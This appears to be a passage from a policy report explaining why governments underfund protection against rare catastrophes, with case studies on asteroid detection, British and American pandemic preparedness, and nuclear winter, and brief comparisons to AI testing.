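The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Flood insurance is a good test of this because researchers can count the policies. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that American communities bought about 9% more flood insurance in the year after a flood, even though the risk of another flood had hardly changed. Purchases then drifted back to their old level over roughly nine years. Communities that had stayed dry but watched the same local television stations also bought more, though the increase was only about a third as large.

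The public worries less than experts do about dangers so rare that nobody has experienced them, because people have no such event to recall. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls this "the tragedy of the uncommons", in contrast to the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse something they share, such as a fishery, and can watch it decline.

Wiener adds that people grow numb as the number of possible victims rises, and that the threat of punishment becomes a weaker deterrent. A company can't pay for harm larger than everything it owns. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue the company or vote out the ministers who failed to regulate it.

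The work on numbness comes mainly from the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues. In one experiment from the 1990s, they asked people how many lives a $10 million medical grant would have to save to be worth making. When the disease killed 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000 lives. When it killed 290,000, the median rose to 100,000. The first group would therefore have paid up to about $1,100 per life saved, and the second only $100. People seem to have valued each life less when the disease killed more people.

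Other evidence for numbness has held up less well. In 2007, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported that people gave more than twice as much to charity after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 people and found no such effect.

Memory of past disasters also explains little of the support for public spending. PreventionWeb suggests that Americans demand little protection from earthquakes because many of them, even those who feel tremors regularly, misjudge the chance of a major one. Bechtel and Mannino surveyed more than 2,000 people to test the idea, described in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), that living through a disaster teaches people the value of preparing. They found that people in places prone to wildfires or hurricanes were no keener on preparedness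 spending than anyone else.

This could be consistent with the insurance figures if experience leads people to protect themselves but not to ask for protection they would share with others. For instance, Californians who had been through Covid-19 lockdowns became more willing to store water at home in case of an earthquake. Voters in Healy and Malhotra's data also preferred private benefits.

Memory does not easily explain spending on nuclear weapons. Few Americans alive today remember a nuclear attack, and the US mainland has never suffered one, yet the Pentagon wants $71.4 billion for its nuclear forces. Films, drills and a named enemy seem to have made the danger vivid to people who never experienced it. There have been many films about AI catastrophe too, but they have had much less effect on budgets.

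If lack of memory is the problem, exercises should help, because they give officials something close to an experience. Exercises may not be enough, though. Officials who took part in the Hurricane Pam exercise still lacked the money to finish preparing for the disaster it simulated. Setting funding in law soon after a real disaster may do more, since the funding can continue after memories of the disaster fade.

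### Protection is shared across borders and generations

Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected damage around the world, spread in proportion to the size of each country's economy.

- The United States, with about a quarter of the world economy, avoids $25 billion of damage and gains even if it pays the whole cost.
- Britain, with about 3%, avoids $3 billion and would lose $7 billion by paying alone.

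The world would gain $90 billion. But any country with less than a tenth of the world economy does better if another country pays, and only the United States and China have a larger share than that. Governments can therefore fail to address a threat to everyone even when they all agree that addressing it would be worthwhile. Large countries can be expected to pay for most of the protection that exists, as the United States does for the search for dangerous asteroids.

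Governments also tend to put off protection when its benefits are far in the future. If ministers fund protection that starts to work in 2080, today's voters pay for it, but the people it benefits cannot vote yet. Each generation can leave the expense to the next for the same reason.

The agreement to protect the ozone layer is the best evidence that the size of a country's own benefit matters. In Montreal in 1987, governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the layer, which shields people from the sun's ultraviolet rays. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Cass Sunstein reported that the American government expected the cuts to cost the United States about $21 billion. It estimated the country's benefits at $1.36 trillion if it acted alone and $3.58 trillion if the rest of the world joined in. The United States had no reason to wait, since the benefits of acting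 alone were about 65 times the cost, and it pushed hard for the treaty.

The ozone case fits this explanation's claim about borders but not its claim about generations. Much of the estimated benefit came from preventing skin cancers, some as late as 2165. A government under ordinary electoral pressure accepted costs to benefit people who would be born long after it left office, probably because the costs were low and companies were close to having substitutes for the chemicals.

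Benefits shared with other countries are also a weak excuse for the richest countries to neglect cheap measures. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme passes a cost-benefit test that counts only American lives, and a larger testing budget would cost far less. Shared benefits better explain why governments put off expensive steps, such as slowing AI development, where one country would bear the whole cost and every country would be safer. Treaties and joint funds are the natural remedy, provided that governments can check whether the others are complying.

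### Waiting can be reasonable

Delay is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a government is considering a measure against a possible danger, at a cost of $10 billion that it can't get back. There is a 30% chance that the danger is real, and if it is, the measure will prevent $40 billion of harm. Researchers expect to know for certain within a year whether the danger is real.

- Acting now is worth 0.3 × 40 − 10 = $2 billion.
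- Waiting, then acting only if the danger is real, is worth 0.3 × (40 − 10) = $9 billion.

The measure would pass a cost-benefit test today, but waiting is worth $7 billion more because there is a 70% chance that the danger turns out not to exist and the government keeps its $10 billion. Economists call this gain option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

The example assumes that the research will succeed and that the harm can't arrive first. To relax both assumptions, let r be the chance that the research settles the question within the year. Let q be the chance that, if the danger is real, it strikes before the year is over. If the research fails, the government buys the protection anyway, a year late. The advantage of waiting, in billions of dollars, is then:

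7r − 9q

The 7 is the expected saving on needless protection (0.7 × 10), and the 9 is the expected net benefit of protection that would have come too late (0.3 × 30).

| Chance that research settles the question (r) | Chance that a real danger strikes first (q) | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +$7.0 billion |
| 50% | 10% | +$2.6 billion |
| 10% | 10% | −$0.2 billion |
| 0% | 10% | −$0.9 billion |

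In the bottom row, nobody is doing research, and the government is only hoping for the best. "Wait and see" is a reasonable policy only if somebody has the money and the means to study the threat, and if the answer comes early enough to build the protection.

A government loses little flexibility by adopting measures it can reverse later. If the danger fades, it can move its AI specialists to other work and stop funding tests. A long halt to AI development would be harder to justify this way, because nobody could recover the benefits lost during the halt. The same reasoning can favour caution about releasing downloadable models, because a company that waits can still release a model later, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

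In line with this approach, Willis and colleagues at RAND recommended plans for dangers where the evidence is adequate and a larger federal research programme to reduce uncertainty about the rest. Clarke and Eddy are suspicious of further study as a response to a warning, because officials can commission it to look busy. The managers at Fukushima asked for more research and left the plant unprotected while they waited. One way to tell a sensible delay from an excuse is to ask whether officials have said in advance which finding would make them act, and by what date they expect it.

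### How to tell the explanations apart

Low spending on preventing AI catastrophe fits all five explanations. Voters can't see the benefits of prevention, several departments share the problem, nothing like it has happened, the harm would be worldwide, and the evidence is improving quickly. So we can't tell from AI alone which explanation matters most. Older threats differ from one another in these respects, so how governments handled them is more informative.

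| Suspected cause | When spending should rise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| What voters reward | When news coverage or a ballot lets voters give credit for prevention | Publicity, ballot measures, or funds outside the yearly budget |
| Existing missions | When one office gets the duty and the money, even without a disaster | A named owner with its own budget |
| Memory and numbness | Just after a vivid disaster, then fading over several years | Exercises, and spending fixed in law while memories are fresh |
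| Shared protection | When one large country gains enough to pay alone, or countries agree to split the cost | Treaties and joint funds |
| Reasonable waiting | When the evidence improves or protection gets cheaper | Research with a deadline and an agreed trigger for action |

### How the remedies have fared

The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), as senators introduced it, would have made federal departments plan for catastrophes under strict deadlines. The president would have had 90 days to set up a committee of senior officials from across the government, and a year to give Congress a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs, such as food, water and shelter, after a catastrophe.

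The final law has neither the committee nor the deadline for the strategy. The U.S. Code instead requires the Department of Homeland Security to add a catastrophe annex to the federal government's main emergency plans, but sets no deadline. Officials must test the annex in an exercise within a year of adding it and report to Congress within a year of the exercise, so neither time limit applies until the annex is added.

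The annex would be hard to write because planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy fighting elsewhere to help much. It is unclear whether anyone has written it. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, has listed annexes for food and agriculture, power cuts, oil and chemical accidents, and nuclear and biological incidents. But it keeps some plans from the public for security reasons, so a general catastrophe annex could exist without outsiders knowing.

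Nearly two years after the Act passed, people outside the government were still pressing officials to implement it. In September 2024, members of Congress met representatives of FEMA and RAND to discuss how to carry it out. The advocacy group Global Shield hosted the meeting, according to Founders Pledge, which helped to fund the event's organisers.

The same law did set a deadline for the assessment of catastrophic risks. The U.S. Code required it within a year of 23 December 2022. Willis and colleagues' study for the department came out late, in 2024, but is publicly available. The deadline may not explain the whole difference, because a report is easier to produce than a plan for a collapsed country.

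The Trump administration has since taken a different approach. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) does not mention the 2022 Act. It calls for assessing risk realistically, not on the basis of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", and gives states more responsibility for emergencies. A council reviewing FEMA also wanted states to lead, with federal support, but NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026) lists standards for catastrophic planning and exercises among the council's proposals.

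Relying more on states makes sense for storms and floods that they can handle, but the 2022 Act requires federal planners to prepare for cases where state governments have stopped working. The administration accepts a federal role in events that "no state can manage alone", so it could still write the annex without contradicting its strategy.

Deadlines can slip even when a president sets them. In March 2025, President Trump ordered officials to develop a National Risk Register within 240 days, as reported in MeriTalk's *Trump National Resilience Strategy Pushing Risk Management to States*. The deadline fell in mid-November. Michael Waltz, the national security adviser and one of the two officials named to lead the work, left that post about six weeks after the order. In June 2026, the White House was still describing the register as something to be implemented.

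Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Once in each parliamentary term, the government sends parliament a report on long-term questions, and the committee writes a reply. The committee also commissions studies, and its 17 members can discuss the 2040s without the pressure of an upcoming vote. But it doesn't normally handle bills or budgets, so ministers can receive its work without changing their policies.

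When Covid-19 arrived, Finland had a large store of masks and other medical supplies, which many European countries lacked. The supplies came from the National Emergency Supply Agency, a separate body with legal duties and a fund fed by a levy on energy. It had been able to buy them years earlier, when nobody was worried. The agency still made mistakes, and its head resigned in April 2020 after it bought a large batch of unsuitable masks.

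Wales went further than Finland by passing a law for future generations in 2015, which requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A Future Generations Commissioner reviews how well they do this. Public bodies must follow the commissioner's recommendations or explain why they haven't, but the commissioner can't block a decision. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister cited the cost and the damage to wildlife, so it is unclear how much Howe's opposition mattered. The courts have given the law little force. A judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure and described its duties as vague and aspirational.

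Offices with more power may not last as long. From 2001, Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations who could demand information from ministries and could, in practice, delay bills by asking for time to comment on them. Members of parliament came to resent these powers and did not replace the commissioner when the first term ended in 2006.

Reforms can also come undone after they are completed. A cybersecurity commission set up by Congress made 82 recommendations, and its successor, CSC 2.0 (2025), tracks their progress. The share the government had fully carried out fell from 48% to 35% in a single year. Nearly a quarter of the completed reforms had come undone, the first reversal on that scale. So a count of new offices and laws will overstate progress unless someone checks later whether they still work.

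Clarke and Eddy want a National Warning Office in the White House that would look for coming disasters and bring the relevant agencies together. No president has created one, although Congress set up a narrower White House office for pandemics. The closest test of how such an office would handle AI may be the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created in 2021 to coordinate federal cybersecurity policy. When Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears of AI-driven hacking in 2026, Lawfare found it unclear whether that office was leading the government's response.

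Others propose a national chief risk officer, modelled on the bank executives who check risks their colleagues want to take. A House of Lords committee recommended one for Britain in 2021, but the government instead appointed a head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office. In the United States, a bill from Representative Scott Peters would make a member of the National Security Council's staff the Chief Resilience Officer. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Scott Peters, 2026) describes a long-term national strategy and coordination across agencies. The first duties in the bill (Office of Rep. Scott Peters, 2026) concern natural hazards and military bases, so the officer might have little to do with AI.

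A warning office or chief risk officer could at least fill the gap in the evidence about false alarms by recording every serious warning it received and the reasons for acting on it or not. Researchers could later count how many warnings came true and test whether any of Clarke and Eddy's 24 factors distinguishes accurate warnings, like Okamura's, from false alarms, like Ehrlich's.

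## What happened with asteroids and pandemics

No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history. Pandemics have killed more than 100 million people since 1918, counting AIDS, according to estimates in the *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's Covid-19 inquiry. Yet the United States has built up its asteroid programme over nearly 30 years, while it has opened and closed White House pandemic offices several times. For 15 years, British officials ranked a flu pandemic as the country's most serious civil emergency risk, but the country was still badly prepared for Covid-19. So neither the frequency of a threat nor its official rank explains which threats governments built lasting protection against.

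### How often asteroids hit

The sizes and frequencies below come from Willis and colleagues at RAND. The last column assumes that the risk is the same every year.

| Diameter | Area devastated | Average time between impacts | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 metres | A city | 100 years | 63% |
| About 300 metres | A country | 100,000 years | 0.1% |
| About 3 kilometres | The whole planet | 10 million years | 0.001% |

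Most small asteroids hit the sea or thinly populated land, so the top row is less alarming than it looks. A small asteroid flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest in 1908 but killed few people, if any.

### From finding asteroids to moving one

In July 1994, astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as Earth. A US House committee then asked NASA how it would find large objects that might hit Earth. In 1998, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than 1 kilometre across within ten years. Astronomers reached that goal around 2011, and for most of that time the search cost only about $4 million a year.

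Searching doesn't move any asteroids, but it can show that most of them will miss. Suppose, as before, that a 3-kilometre asteroid would kill all eight billion people, an expected loss of 800 deaths a year. If astronomers find 90% of these asteroids and none is on course to hit, only the other 10% remain a danger for the next century or so:

- expected deaths ruled out: 0.9 × 800 = 720 a year
- American share, at 4.25% of the world's population: about 31 a year
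- value at $14.2 million a life: about $430 million a year

That is more than 100 times the cost of the search, so it made sense for the United States to pay for it alone.

In 2005 Congress set a harder target, giving NASA until the end of 2020 to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across, but it did not provide the money. A 140-metre asteroid reflects about a fiftieth as much light as a 1-kilometre one, so astronomers needed better telescopes. NASA told Congress in 2007 that it could not meet the deadline on its existing budget, and by the end of 2020 astronomers had found only about 40%. NASA had come much closer to meeting the 1998 goal on time, although no law required it, because existing telescopes were good enough.

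The programme also lacked a proper office for years. In 2014, NASA's inspector general found one official managing a loose collection of projects, although the budget had grown from $4 million to $40 million in five years. NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, and Congress wrote the office into law in 2022.

That September, NASA crashed a half-tonne spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one. NASA needed to shorten the orbit by 73 seconds for the test to count as a success, and the crash shortened it by about 33 minutes. DART cost roughly $325 million and showed that people can change an asteroid's path, but it altered the speed of Dimorphos by only about 2.7 millimetres a second. Over ten years, a push that size moves an asteroid about 850 kilometres, or up to three times as far once the change in its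 orbit builds up. Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so protecting Earth would take a bigger push, several spacecraft or decades of warning.

### The alarm over 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. It was about 60 metres across, big enough to devastate a city. By 18 February 2025, NASA had put the chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 at 3.1%, the highest it had ever given for an asteroid that large. Within a week, the figure had fallen to 0.004%.

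The chance rose before it fell because of how astronomers calculate it. Suppose early measurements put the asteroid's future position anywhere along a line that crosses Earth and is 100 times as long as Earth is wide. The chance of a hit is 1 in 100. Better measurements shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 1 in 32, or 3.1%. If further measurements shorten the line so that Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing.

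NASA did not need to start building another DART spacecraft in those weeks. The possible impact was almost eight years away, and astronomers expected better measurements soon, so waiting carried little risk. Delay makes sense when someone is collecting the evidence and there will still be time to act on it.

The case also exposed a gap in the law, which sets NASA a target only for asteroids of at least 140 metres. YR4 was 60 metres, so NASA could meet the target and still miss the next asteroid of that size.

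### A telescope that survived budget cuts

NASA's next step is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for the heat of asteroids too dark to see easily in visible light. The Space Review reports that it will cost $1.2 billion and that NASA has promised to launch it by June 2028 but could do so in autumn 2027. The Journal of Space Commerce's *Planetary Defense Space Telescope Launch Services Contract Awarded* gives September 2027 as the earliest date. The telescope will need about a decade to bring the survey to 90%, so NASA will probably meet the target set in 2005 nearly 20 years late.

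For years, the telescope's designers entered it in NASA's competitions for planetary science missions, and it lost to projects that promised more scientific discoveries. In 2019, NASA took it out of the competitions and agreed to fund it as planetary defence. Three years later, the agency proposed cutting the telescope's budget sharply and delaying its launch by two years. The National Space Society, an advocacy group, joined the Planetary Society in lobbying the House for more money. It argued that the whole project cost about as much as some flagship programmes receive in a year. House appropriators restored enough money to keep the project going.

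Planetary defence funding has since fared better than funding for most of NASA's science. In its budget request for 2026, NASA (2025) proposed cutting planetary science by 32% from its 2024 level but raising planetary defence from $296.7 million to $304.2 million. *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reported that the House's draft bill for 2027 would cut NASA's science funding by 17% but give NEO Surveyor $283.7 million to keep its launch on schedule.

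Most of the 2026 request for planetary defence was for one telescope, and the rest came to about $38 million. NASA expected the total to fall to $81 million in 2028, when most of the spending on the telescope would be over, so the lasting programme is fairly small. Even so, the total 2026 request was about 11 times the $28 million proposed for AI testing at CAISI.

### Why the asteroid programme lasted

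Officials could measure progress in finding asteroids because astronomers have a good estimate of how many large ones exist. Congress could see that NASA had found 40% of them and ask about the rest. This made even the missed deadline useful, since supporters of NEO Surveyor could point to a legal target that NASA had not met.

Planetary defence was also cheap, with the 2026 request for it at about 1.2% of NASA's budget. The public supported the work. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, while 12% said the same of sending people to the Moon.

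NASA already had astronomers and spacecraft engineers, many of whom wanted to work on planetary defence, but the asteroid telescope stalled while it had to compete as pure science. It moved ahead after there was an office responsible for planetary defence. This supports the explanation that departments neglect threats outside their existing missions.

No industry profits from asteroid impacts, so none lobbied against the search for asteroids, and universities and contractors gained from it. *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* describes broad support from both parties at a House hearing, where members also worried about cuts to the rest of NASA's science.

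Memory of recent impacts explains less of the spending on asteroids. The comet that hit Jupiter helped to start the search, and the budget doubled after a 20-metre asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people. But the budget had already grown fivefold in the few years before then, and it did not fall back afterwards, whereas purchases of flood insurance rise after a flood and then decline.

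### Britain's highest risk

When Matt Hancock became Britain's health secretary in July 2018, officials told him in briefing notes that pandemic flu was the government's highest risk. They put the chance at 3% a year, because there had been three flu pandemics in the 20th century. They estimated that a reasonable worst case would kill 750,000 people. It would be a mistake to multiply the two figures to get 22,500 expected deaths a year, because the 3% covers mild pandemics too. According to Hallett's report, the three pandemics killed about 270,500 people in Britain, an average of 2,705 a year over the century. Roughly 1,700 people die on British roads each year, so the high ranking was reasonable.

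The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' readiness for epidemics, ranked Britain second in the world, behind the United States. Hallett, a retired judge who chairs the inquiry, concluded that Britain was in fact "ill prepared" for any catastrophic emergency, let alone Covid-19.

One cause was the way officials used reasonable worst-case scenarios. For infectious disease, the 2019 assessment had only two:

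| Scenario | Deaths | People ill |
|---|---|---|
| Flu pandemic | 820,000 | 32.8 million |
| New infectious disease other than flu | 200 | 2,000 |

Officials based the second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which killed 774 people worldwide and none in Britain. Their scientific advisers had warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or severity of anything beyond that. The assessment therefore had no entry for a new disease that spread as widely as flu. By June 2023, Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in Britain, over 1,100 times the number of deaths in the scenario.

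Scenarios also caused problems during the outbreak. Mark Sedwill, then head of the civil service, told the inquiry that the government was slow to act at first because it focused too much on how likely the worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

### Planning for the wrong disease

Britain's only pandemic plan dated from 2011 and concerned flu. It was meant to work for other diseases too, but it was based on the assumption that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading. Local planners were told to prepare for as many as 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks, which mostly meant being able to care for the sick and bury the dead.

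Britain's 2011 strategy assumed that the disease would reach everyone anyway, which gave the health department little reason to build mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine. Britain could trace only a few hundred cases. In 2016, the department suspended its research on how East Asian countries used quarantine so that staff could do other work. The Treasury had no plan for paying people to stay at home. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown.

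Hancock told the inquiry that giving up on containment was a bigger mistake than choosing flu as the disease to plan for. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed, but thought the country also needed a plan for when containment fails. Beyond flu, the government's risk assessments had said for years that there was a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

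Several departments argued that nobody could have foreseen Covid-19. Hallett disagreed because two other dangerous coronaviruses had emerged since 2002, but she accepted that no country could have been fully ready for a new disease on this scale. Katharine Hammond, who ran the emergency planning unit, said it had too few staff to write several scenarios for each risk.

South Korea is the best evidence that Britain could have done more. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015, the country strengthened its testing and tracing. By the end of 2020, Covid-19 had killed about 900 people in South Korea and more than 70,000 in Britain, whose population is only about 30% larger. The countries differed in other ways, including how strictly they controlled their borders, but the gap in deaths is too large to dismiss. South Korea's response to MERS also fits the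 idea that governments prepare after disasters they can remember.

### Staff who moved to Brexit

In October 2016, British officials rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and drew 22 lessons. By June 2020, they had not finished acting on 14 of them. Many of the people responsible had been working on Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019, the emergency planning unit stopped all but a few essential tasks to concentrate on it. Scotland's pandemic flu board did not meet for about seven months.

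The pandemic planning was already two years behind, and Hallett found that it would have been late even without Brexit. The Cabinet Office had moved staff between priorities for at least 32 emergencies since 2009. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that the Brexit work had left the government "match fit" for Covid-19, because it had hired about 15,000 extra people and learned more about supplies of medicine. Those people could help once the virus arrived, but they could not make up for the unfinished plans to expand hospital and social care.

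Hallett wants governments to treat preparation for such emergencies in much the same way as a threat from a hostile state. In 2019, Britain moved staff from pandemic planning to Brexit preparations, but it still kept at least one submarine with nuclear missiles on patrol, as it has since 1969.

The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) fills the gap that Covid-19 exposed, with separate scenarios for a flu pandemic and a coronavirus pandemic. But the agency did not score "Disease X", a serious disease that nobody has yet identified, because it considered its method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. It expects such a disease to resemble one of its other scenarios, which is close to what officials assumed in 2011.

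### The White House offices that came and went

American presidents have repeatedly reorganised the White House staff who work on pandemics. The Daily Signal's *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office* says that President Obama closed a health security office in 2009 and opened another after Ebola spread in West Africa in 2014. In May 2018, President Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, merged the newer office into a larger one that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction.

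People still argue about the merger. CSIS's *Health Security Downgraded at the White House* blamed it on fading memories of Ebola and Bolton's wish for more control. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged office, replied in an article republished by the Hudson Institute that nobody had dissolved the team and that its staff were strong and skilled. Either way, the merger can explain only part of what went wrong in 2020, because the faulty early test kits, for example, came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

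Congress tried to end the cycle in December 2022 with a law requiring a White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The office opened the following summer under Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired general (AABB, 2023). Its staff peaked at 15, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, or about 20, according to Goodman's *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*.

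All of them left when the Biden administration ended. Trump's choice to lead the office resigned in mid-2025, and the office was then empty for about a year. In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in Congo, the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, to run it with no other staff. A second specialist returned to the National Security Council. The White House told NOTUS that three of its councils were handling pandemic preparedness together.

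There is a reasonable argument for combining these jobs, since a separate pandemic office had split pandemic work from the rest of biodefence, as the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* notes. But it also reports that the White House's biological security staff fell from as many as 30 people to, at times, nobody full-time. By August 2026, the administration was trying to rebuild its defences against biological attack, partly because of fears about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026).

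Congress wrote both the pandemic office and NASA's asteroid office into law in 2022, but only the asteroid office kept working without a break. A president can leave an office empty even when the law requires it to exist. NASA's office had a telescope under construction and sits inside an agency whose staff mostly stay when the president changes. The pandemic office consisted mainly of advisers to one president, and the next president had little reason to keep them.

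### Emergency money and routine money

Congress spent trillions of dollars responding to Covid-19 but added very little funding for routine preparation. The main federal grant that helps states prepare for health emergencies rose from $670 million in 2018 to $735 million in 2023. Prices rose by about 21% over those years, so the grant was worth roughly a tenth less in 2023 than in 2018. In 2022, President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not provide it.

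In August 2025, the Trump administration cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop vaccines with the mRNA technology used against Covid-19. It also proposed ending a $240 million programme that helps hospitals prepare. American Oversight, a campaign group investigating the administration, also points to staff cuts at health agencies and delays to billions of dollars in grants. Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser during Covid-19, instead blames the Biden administration in *How Donald Trump Can Fix US Biodefense*, arguing that it underfunded preparedness and mismanaged the national stockpile of medical supplies.

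### What protected one programme and not the others

| | US asteroid programme | British pandemic planning before 2020 | White House pandemic office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | At NASA since 2016 | Health department, with the Cabinet Office | Required since 2022, empty for about a year |
| Steady staff and money | Yes, though small apart from one telescope | No, staff moved to other emergencies | No, staff left with the president |
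| Deadline | 2020 for the 140-metre survey, missed | 2018 for the lessons of Cygnus, missed | None for the office's main work |
| Measure of progress | Share of asteroids found | Lessons completed, but not published regularly | No single measure |

British pandemic planning failed even though flu was at the top of the government's list of risks and a department was responsible for preparing for it. The ranking did not secure preparation, because officials could keep flu at the top of the list while moving the people working on it elsewhere. The asteroid programme also missed its deadline, but it kept its staff and money, and anyone could see how much work remained.

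The pandemic record mainly supports two of the five explanations for delay. The United States opened pandemic offices after Ebola and Covid-19 and shrank them a few years later, as one would expect if attention depends on memory. In Britain, urgent work on Brexit displaced preparation for a pandemic that might not happen for decades. Changes of president also damaged preparation in the United States. None of the five explanations fully accounts for that, since Trump and Biden had lived through the same pandemic.

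Cost is a simpler reason for the difference. Finding asteroids takes a few telescopes, but preparing for a pandemic means maintaining spare hospital beds, laboratories and trained staff in every region, year after year. Governments are tempted to cut these because they look idle until an outbreak begins.

### How far this applies to AI

Like the search for asteroids, testing AI models is cheap by government standards, and it need not stop anyone from using AI. CAISI's staff also want to do it. But there is no fixed number of dangerous AI systems to find, and testers have to start again with each new model, whereas astronomers can still use an orbit they calculated in 1998. NASA could also practise on a harmless asteroid that behaves much like a dangerous one, but researchers can't be sure that a weak AI system will behave like a far more capable one.

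The bigger difference is that AI has commercial backers and could bring large benefits, including medical ones. Companies that would lose money if a regulator delayed a model can afford to lobby against the delay. But AI companies also employ many of the people who understand the danger, and the companies can afford to pay for safety work themselves.

A closer comparison for limits on AI is gain-of-function research, in which scientists may make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Like AI, it has supporters who expect it to save lives. In May 2025, Trump ordered a pause in dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials up to 180 days to write new rules. More than a year later, NOTUS reported that officials had not released the rules. A former official blamed turnover among the White House staff who were supposed to finish them.

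## What happened with nuclear winter and sea-level rise

Scientists can observe asteroids and pandemics, but nobody has seen a nuclear winter, and the highest sea levels thought possible this century are still decades away. Governments therefore rely mainly on models to assess both risks. The Netherlands spends more than €1 billion a year on water defences, partly because of projected sea-level rise. Nuclear-armed states, however, have done very little about the possibility that a nuclear war would starve people far from the fighting.

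### From burning cities to failed harvests

The theory of nuclear winter has four steps:

1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire. With enough fuel and little wind, the fires may merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and drives hot smoke upwards.
2. Some of the smoke is black soot. Below about 12 kilometres, rain soon washes it out. In the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, sunlight heats the soot and lifts it higher, and it can stay there for years.
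3. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. Land cools within weeks, and less rain falls.
4. Crops ripen too slowly or die of cold. Countries that normally export food keep it, and people elsewhere starve.

Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues made the first full calculation of nuclear winter in 1983. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) describes its main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war between the United States and the Soviet Union. A month later, temperatures on land would be about −20°C, and they would stay below normal for 300 days. Critics objected that the model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. Many later models showed less extreme cooling, but most still showed serious effects worldwide.

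In 2022, researchers combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would go hungry.

| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Warheads | Direct deaths | Fall in calories from main crops | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 7% | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | Up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
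| Russia against the United States and its allies | 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | About 90% | 5.3 billion |

Hunger would kill roughly 9 to 15 times as many people as the explosions. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a notice for a lecture by Brian Toon of the 1983 team, gives a similar ratio but describes deaths from environmental changes as difficult to predict.

The last column depends heavily on what survivors do. Its figures are for a world in which countries stop trading food and people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. If people ate all of the animals' grain, wasted no food at home and shared supplies equally worldwide, there would be enough for everyone even in the middle row's scenario. Perfect sharing is unrealistic, but governments could plan for rationing and trade without first settling how cold it would get.

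The bottom row may assume too large a war. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, uses 2,000 warheads in its largest scenario. It also found that some earlier studies had assumed countries would fire their whole arsenals, when they would more likely fire about half.

### How much of the smoke rises

The main scientific dispute is whether the soot would rise high into the atmosphere, but many studies start with it already there. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), for example, reuses simulations that begin with 5 million or 150 million tonnes of soot at that height.

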